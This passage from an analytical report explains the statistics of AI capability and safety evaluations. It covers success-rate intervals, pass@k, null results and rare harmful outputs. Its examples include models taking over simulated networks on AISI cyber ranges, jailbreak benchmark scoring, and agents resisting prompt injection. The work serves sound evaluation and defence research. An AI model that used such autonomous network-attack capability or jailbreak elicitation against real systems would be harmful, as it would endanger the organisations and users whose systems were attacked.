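The evidence for the total was a review in which security contractors hired by Anthropic checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A larger review found less agreement. By May 22, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had rated 6,202 findings in open-source software as high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (about 91%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 (about 62%) as high or critical, so exact agreement on severity was at most 62%.

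On November 2, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first three rows support "thousands" of real flaws, but not quite thousands of zero-days, because the firms' count includes flaws that had already been reported and some that the maintainers don't plan to fix. The 94% confirmation rate can't safely be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check.

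Maintainers are a more independent source, since they know the code and Anthropic doesn't pay them to review it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their severity ratings with Claude's on the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined five reported flaws and confirmed one. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. By contrast, in one version of Firefox, Mozilla's developers fixed 271 flaws that they had found while testing Mythos Preview.

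Garrity also questions the confirmation rate because Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is weaker than it looks because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company withdraws an entry both when it retracts a finding and when it edits the details, which gives the entry a new hash.

It is still partly unclear whether other tools could have found the same flaws. Automated testing tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a video library, five million times without catching the problem, so Mythos Preview clearly added something beyond those tools. Comparisons with other AI models are less conclusive. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Even with that help, Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, once,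 and Kimi K2 found none. But the six flaws were chosen for their link to Mythos Preview, which favors it in any comparison. A fairer test would also include flaws that the other models had found first.

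## Repeated trials: what a success rate shows

A frequency claim needs repeated trials under one protocol. Some of the clearest published examples come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one range, The Last Ones, to simulate the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

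The success rate in those ten runs was 30%, but it is harder to determine how often the model would succeed if AISI kept running the same test.

### What ten trials can show

Suppose each trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k successes in n trials is then

Pr(k successes) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Testers know k and n and want to know p. The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the p at which k or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the p at which k or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time.

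Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 trials on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its underlying success rate. More trials would narrow this range slowly, and even 30 successes in 100 trials would leave a range of 21% to 40%.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10, but the interval for 6 of 10 is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap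 of three or more would still appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is better, since no model had finished that range before, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

A success rate also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same rate as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI thinks the difference between versions partly explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some were looking at tests of the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and others at tests of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

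The interval assumes that the testers decided on the number of trials in advance and reported all of them. If they stop at the first success instead, the reported rate will usually be too high. A model with a true rate of 10% might succeed on the first try, which gives a reported rate of 100%, or on the twentieth, which gives 5%. Across many such tests, the reported rates would average about 26%.

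AISI itself concluded in April that the model was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. This is a possibility claim, more modest than a claim that the model succeeds 30% of the time, and three successes are plenty of evidence for it.

### At least one success, or all of them

Pass@5 is the chance of at least one success in five trials. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of success, pass@5 is 1 − (1 − p)^5. Testers don't know p, but they can estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n trials. Using c/n in the formula gives a result that is too low on average, because an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

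Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fixed this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper from OpenAI. Their estimator is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k of the n trials, and C(n − c, k) counts the ways to choose k trials that all failed. There are 252 ways to choose five of Mythos Preview's first ten runs on The Last Ones, and 21 of those choices include no success. So the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while the cruder method gives 83%.

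This estimator is unbiased, which means that its errors would average out to zero if AISI repeated the ten-run test many times, but the 92% from this one test could still be far off. At the lower end of the interval for p, pass@5 would be only 29%, and at the upper end it would be over 99%. The estimate is also based only on the trials that testers ran. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten runs, so any eight of them must include a success, and the formula gives a pass@8 of 100% even though eight new attempts could all fail.

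The opposite measure is pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, use the matching estimator:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten runs. Three of the 45 possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, is about 7%. The chance that three runs all succeed is under 1%. The same ten runs therefore give an attacker a 92% chance of success if one success in five runs is enough, but a chance below 1% if three runs in a row must succeed.

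Aleksandrov and colleagues use pass^k to measure defense. DUMA-Bench tests whether AI agents resist attacks such as poisoned documents, and a trial counts as a success if the agent doesn't break its security rules. An agent that resists k attacks in a row is the same event as an attacker who fails k times in a row, so

pass^k for the defender = 1 − pass@k for the attacker

If attacks are independent, an agent that resists 99% of them has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

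### An average over tasks hides the spread

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, and reports usually give the average success rate. The average doesn't determine pass@k. Suppose one model succeeds 30% of the time on every task, while another succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest:

| | 30% on every task | 60% on half, 0% on half |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 30% | 30% |
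| pass@5 | 83% | 49.5% |
| pass^5 | 0.2% | 3.9% |

With five attempts per task, the first model solves most of the benchmark, while the second still solves only about half because retrying doesn't help with tasks it can't do. The second model is better for anyone who needs five successes in a row. To calculate pass@k correctly, testers have to estimate it for each task and then average the results. This requires the number of successes on each task, so readers can't calculate pass@k from the average success rate alone.

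The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on a benchmark of ten long attack scenarios and reports at least one success on nine of them. Since the model never succeeded on one scenario, its average success rate on the other nine must have been about 66%.

Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter tasks, which Irregular calls Atomic Challenges, at least once, but it was less reliable in evasion than that count suggests. Its average success rate was 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and 100% in the other two groups, network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. Both unsolved tasks must therefore be evasion tasks. An "at least once" count also rises with the number of attempts, and Irregular's summary doesn't give the number of attempts per task.

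Irregular's largest test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular labeled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, so a larger share of Easy challenges would have raised its overall success rate. The labels are predictions, and the Hard challenges turned out to be easier for Astra than the Medium ones. Irregular concluded that Astra could "consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets". The results support "across a range of targets" better than "consistently", since Astra left most of the challenges unsolved.

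### When trials resemble one another

All these formulas assume independent trials. Real trials often share something, such as a prompt, a target or a gap in the model's knowledge, and ten such trials contain less information than ten independent ones.

Suppose the invented institute had run its 100 trials as ten attempts on each of ten servers. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

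n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per server and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same server. If ρ is 0, the institute has 100 independent trials. If ρ is 1, every attempt on a given server ends the same way, and the institute has learned only as much as ten trials would have told it. Even a modest ρ of 0.3 reduces the 100 trials to about 27.

DUMA-Bench shows how this can happen. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran each task five times with the agent's randomness switched off, and relied on a simulated user to make the runs differ. But half of their trials had no simulated user, so the five runs of a task may have been nearly identical. Attacks succeeded in 26.9% of those 1,960 trials. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If each set of five counts as one trial, there are only 392 trials and the margin is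 more than 4 points. Their main finding holds either way, because attacks succeeded in 41.1% of the trials with a simulated user, a difference of 14 points.

Correlation between attempts also affects how much an attacker gains by retrying. Retrying works well when failures come from bad luck, such as an early wrong guess that wastes the rest of the run, but badly when they come from something the model doesn't know, because the next run will probably fail in the same place. An attacker who varies the prompt or the model across five attempts may therefore be more likely to succeed at least once than one who repeats the same attempt five times.

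### Scoring rules

A success rate is only as good as its scoring rule, and repetition makes a bad rule worse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. They asked for 100 answers to each request, without any trick to get round the model's refusal training, and counted a request as successful if it produced at least one harmful answer. They judged the answers in four ways:

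| Scoring method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Another language model, judging how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Manual inspection | about 42% |

The first method counts any answer that isn't a recognizable refusal as a success, and some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. When Llama 2 answered each request only once, this method counted no successes, because every answer contained a refusal phrase. With 100 answers per request, a single answer without a refusal phrase was enough for the request to count as a success.

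If a scoring rule wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed answers is 63%, by the same arithmetic as pass@k. Measures like pass^k are instead sensitive to false failures. If the rule wrongly fails 5% of real successes, a model that always succeeds would get a pass^10 of only 60%.

Nguyen and colleagues call the 42% an informal observation, based on one author's subjective judgment, and Llama 2 is far too old for the result to show much about current models. But the gap between 42% and 100% comes entirely from the scoring, since the requests, the model and the number of answers stayed the same.

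Two valid scoring rules can also give different results for the same runs. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run, so its success rate is 30% if only full takeovers count and 69% if each step counts. The average also does not show how far the unsuccessful runs got. The three full takeovers account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed every step.

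### Budgets

Every trial has a limited budget, such as a maximum number of tokens, so a success rate measures how often a model succeeds within that budget. If a model runs out of tokens on step 31, the trial counts as a failure, even if the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens. The token limit also affects comparisons between models. The Decoder describes an AISI chart of steps completed against tokens spent, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones climb steeply after the first million tokens. A test that stopped at one million tokens would not have shown most of the difference between them.

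An attacker with 100 million tokens could make one long attempt or ten short ones. Ten short attempts are better if the model tends either to succeed quickly or to get stuck. But if the attack takes at least 40 million tokens, every short attempt will run out of tokens before finishing, and pass@10 will be zero. So testers can't replace one long trial with many short ones and rely on the pass@k formula to correct for the shorter length.

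The cost of a takeover also includes the cost of failed attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. At the observed success rate on The Last Ones, that average is 3.3. The interval for p gives averages from 1.5 to 15, so an estimate of the cost per takeover could be wrong by a factor of four or more, even if the cost of each attempt is known exactly.

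### Zero Energy

By December, models were getting perfect scores on the same kind of test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no such route and that its design went through a security review.

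*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its one objective was to obtain a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the research systems. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI's own laboratory demonstrations for OpenAI's second Critical condition, which concerns novel attacks against hardened targets.

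GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the 95% interval is

0.025^(1/n)

which for n = 12 is about 74%. A model that failed a quarter of the time would have had about a 3% chance of a perfect score.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate depends on whether an unfinished run counts. AISI wrote that both models solved the range in "every completed run". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Excluding the twelfth run gives 11 of 11, with an interval of 72% to 100%. Counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12, with an interval of 62% to 99.8%.

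Leaving out the lost run is reasonable, because a broken server isn't evidence about the model. But leaving out such runs can distort the success rate even when the faults are unrelated to the attack. Longer runs are more likely to hit a fault, and a run may be long because the model is struggling. This is plausible here, since GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours. One lost run hardly matters. If faults had cut short six of the twelve runs, "every completed run" would still have been true, but the lower bound on the success rate would have been 54%, or 21% with the lost runs counted as failures. A report should give both the number of runs that started and the number that finished.

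"Completed" can also mean "succeeded", as it does in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). In this sense, every model solves all the runs it completes, by definition.

The perfect scores came from a particular protocol. Zorz and Thesis9 list the main conditions, and most of them probably made the attack easier:

| Condition | Probable effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
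| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Higher than in public use |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Higher |
| An unintended error let the models make connections that seemed to come from inside the network | Higher |
| Some Windows protections for stored credentials were off | Higher |
| The systems had no security patches from September 2026 or later | Higher |
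| The models had no internet access and no human help | Lower |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems and no real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

The third condition changes the meaning of the result. The error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The 12 successes are therefore evidence about how often GPT-6.2 Astra gets from a foothold to control of the research systems, not about how often it gets in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

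The interval accounts only for luck among runs on Zero Energy, and all twelve runs had the same network, patches and faulty router. For hardened company networks in general, Zero Energy is a sample of one, and another hundred runs on it wouldn't make that sample larger.

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' abilities, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might all have improved their performance. But 74% is not a floor for success rates against real companies. A security team could lower the rate well below that, and nobody has measured by how much.

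Claims about speed and cost need the same care as claims about success. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) takes its headline time from the fastest of the twelve runs, which cost only about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and these figures are a better basis for an attacker's budget when planning a campaign.

### Time horizons

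The evaluation group METR summarizes many success rates in a single number, the time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to do each task, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. In a simple version of the model,

Pr(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

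where h is the 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of test scores. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and on 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is two hours.

So "eight hours" and "two hours" can both be true of the same model, and each is a frequency claim tied to a specific success rate. The hours measure how long people need to do the tasks, not how long the model works. A model may finish much sooner or, as on Zero Energy, keep going for days.

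AISI uses the same measure for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

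The tests behind the February estimate limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on The Last Ones. Models that keep improving with larger budgets probably have longer horizons than those tests could show.

A time horizon is also an average over tasks, so it hides the spread between them. A 50% horizon of eight hours might mean that the model succeeds half the time on every eight-hour task, or that it always succeeds on half of those tasks and never on the others. Given five independent attempts at each task, the model would solve 97% of the tasks at least once in the first case and 50% in the second.

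### Which rate matters to which attacker

If an attacker can retry in private on a copy of the target, the right measure is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can afford. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts then differs from one that succeeds on 3% mostly in how much the attacker has to spend. If one failure locks the attacker out, the right measure is the single-trial success rate.

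Most attackers are somewhere between the two. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, and each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the campaign. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of eventual success is

r / (r + d(1 − r))

If r is 30% and failures never raise an alarm, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten raises an alarm, the chance of success is 81%, and if half do, it is 46%. If every failure does, the chance is 30%, the same as in a single trial. So d can matter as much as r, and AISI's ranges measure only r. On The Last Ones, there was no penalty for setting off alerts, and on Zero Energy, nobody was there to respond to alerts. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to measuring d, and they are the ones on which Astra hardly improved.

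A sustained operation has to succeed again and again. An attacker might want to shut down five power stations on the same night, or stay inside a network for months while its owners keep changing their defenses. The measure that fits is pass^k, which is much more demanding:

| Success rate of one trial | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 77% |

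The same logic applies within a single long attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. The real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails. But the example shows how a small gain in per-step reliability can double the rate of complete takeovers, and why end-to-end rates may rise suddenly after a long period near zero.

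Claims about sustained operations also need far more trials than claims about retries. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which puts the lower bound for its true success rate at 74%. At that rate, an attacker who made two attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success, so 12 runs are enough to show that retries would almost always work. The chance of five successes in a row would be only 21%. To raise the lower bound for a single run to 95%, AISI would need 72 successes without a failure, and even then the lower bound for five in a row would be 77%.

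## Null results: what zero successes show

Every model tested on AISI's Cooling Tower range failed until May 2026, when the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it. The earlier failures were null results, meaning tests in which no trial succeeded. They were accurate for the models tested, but they didn't show what the next model would do. A null result puts an upper limit on the tested model's success rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

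### The upper limit

Suppose the invented institute's model M had failed all 100 trials. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, the institute would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The intervals for repeated trials left out 2.5% at each end, but with no successes the lower end is zero, so the whole 5% goes to the upper end. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit for n trials is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

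| Trials, all failed | Upper 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Ten failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests.

Even 1,000 failures may not be reassuring if the attacker can retry. With no successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 0.299%, and at that rate someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true for any number of trials, because the limit after n failures is the rate at which n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's overall chance is below 5%, testers need about 58 trials, all of them failures, for every attempt the attacker can make.

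The statistical upper limit also applies only to the success rate under the protocol tested. A better prompt might raise that rate, and the formula does not account for this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the basic limitations of evaluations. That is right if a capability is whatever the model could do under the best possible protocol.

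### Testing a claim of absence

Developers usually want to claim that a model's success rate is below some level that matters. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers choose a safety threshold p₀ and start by assuming that the model's true rate is at least that high. They conclude that the rate is lower only if a model exactly at the threshold would be unlikely to have so few successes. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% significance level, they need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with at most one.

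A safe model can fail this test by bad luck. If M's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, it has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials, and then the testers can't clear it. With 473 trials and one success allowed, the chance of failing to clear M falls to about 8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves, which give the chance of clearing a model at each true rate, so testers can check before they start whether they have planned enough trials.

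They also offer a sequential version. After each trial, testers compare how well the results so far fit a success rate at the threshold and a chosen lower rate, and they stop once the results favor one rate strongly enough. Stopping early is legitimate because the testers fix the rule in advance and the calculation allows for it. When the model lacks the capability, this version takes up to 40% fewer trials on average, which is useful on a range like Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took over 15 hours.

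Testing several capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is right at the threshold on 20 capabilities and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, that chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which here roughly doubles the trials needed for each, from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give the Simes correction, which ranks the results first and is less strict. A correction matters when a developer clears capabilities one at a time. A developer that releases a model only if it passes all 20 tests doesn't need one, because a model with a dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time.

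When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For instance, ten failures in ten trials can't support the claim that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. The tests were too small to show that the models lacked the capabilities, which doesn't mean that the models had them.

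### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

A threshold test gives a yes or a no. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs. The setting is a benchmark of harmful requests, so a "success" is now a harmful answer and a clean result is one with none. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

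Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favors the lower rate.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to them. If the higher rate, p, is 1%, Λ is about 0.07, and a reader who started with even odds should put the chance of the higher rate at 7%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the same reader should only go from 50% to 44%. The clean result is much weaker evidence in the second case because harmful answers would be rare at either rate. A model with the higher rate would have a clean result 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77%.

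Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean trials are needed:

| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for everything in the first column but very little in the others. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, then for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no harmful answers can't halve the odds. Kaur argues that below this threshold, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. Nobody has measured the harm rates for most weapons-related categories, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular one falls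 below the threshold. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers raises the measured rate and might move a category above it.

Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results are evidence for a lower harm rate. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate would give two or three, so even one harmful answer favors the lower rate. The finding is easy to misread, but it doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a proven failure. One reproducible harmful answer is enough to show that the model can produce one, and no number of clean results can show that it can't.

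### Positive controls

A null result is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if a model with that capability would have failed the test too. Testers can check this by running the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose the institute also tests a model N that has often taken over servers like this one. If N fails all 100 trials too, the test is probably faulty, and M's failures are no evidence that M lacks the capability. They are substantial evidence of that if N succeeds in 90 of the trials.

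Kaur puts this into the likelihood ratio by replacing the harm rates with q₁, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

In one of the paper's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failures are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. So a high success rate against dangerous models doesn't by itself make a failure strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur notes that developers often build reference models, but almost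 none publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial, so n is 1. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the null result look far stronger than it is.

### Rare outputs

When a model has many users, even a tiny failure rate may matter. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a 2024 talk on evaluations developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud described simulating the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year-long deployment and working backwards to a threshold for each test. If there are 100,000 interactions in a year and the developer will accept a 1% chance of a disaster, the rate per interaction must be below about 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take 30 million trials without a failure.

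Ordinary safety tests can miss harmful outputs that appear when a model answers the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get round their refusal training. With randomness turned off and one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With randomness turned on and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

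Some of those successes may be scoring errors, because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. But the rise differs too much between models for a fixed error rate to explain all of it.

Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they developed a cheaper method based on importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from the unsafe version and then correct for the change:

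estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's probability of giving it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success.

The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling that produced 500 answers, none of them harmful, would show only that the rate is below 0.6%.

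The method also showed that a null result on one prompt is weak evidence about another. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester could have sent the original a thousand times, seen no harmful answers, and greatly underestimated how often users would get one.

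The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that answer single questions without reasoning first. The method also estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer, and that rate depends on the model's refusal training as well as its knowledge.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with the other half of the problem, the difference between the few prompts in a test and the huge number in deployment. They estimated each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful output on a given try. Most of the risk comes from the worst few prompts, and the worst prompt in a large set is usually worse than the worst in a small one. They found that it worsens in a regular way. If Q(n) is the elicitation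 probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then approximately

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

where C and b are constants that they estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Q is 1 in 10^6 for n = 100 and 1 in 10^4 for n = 1,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when n increases tenfold. The forecast applies the same proportional reduction to each further tenfold increase, so the exponent falls to about 2.7 and then 1.8. That gives a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no successes.

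The forecasts were good but not precise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. Their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than any useful instructions, because this took much less computation.

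"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and doesn't study what happens when they don't. But attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. The largest deployments it simulates are also only a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. Its method can turn a null result into a useful frequency claim about many more prompts of the same kind, but the forecast may be far too low if attackers invent new kinds.

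### Faults that more trials don't fix

More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a flawed protocol. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including several that null results depend on.

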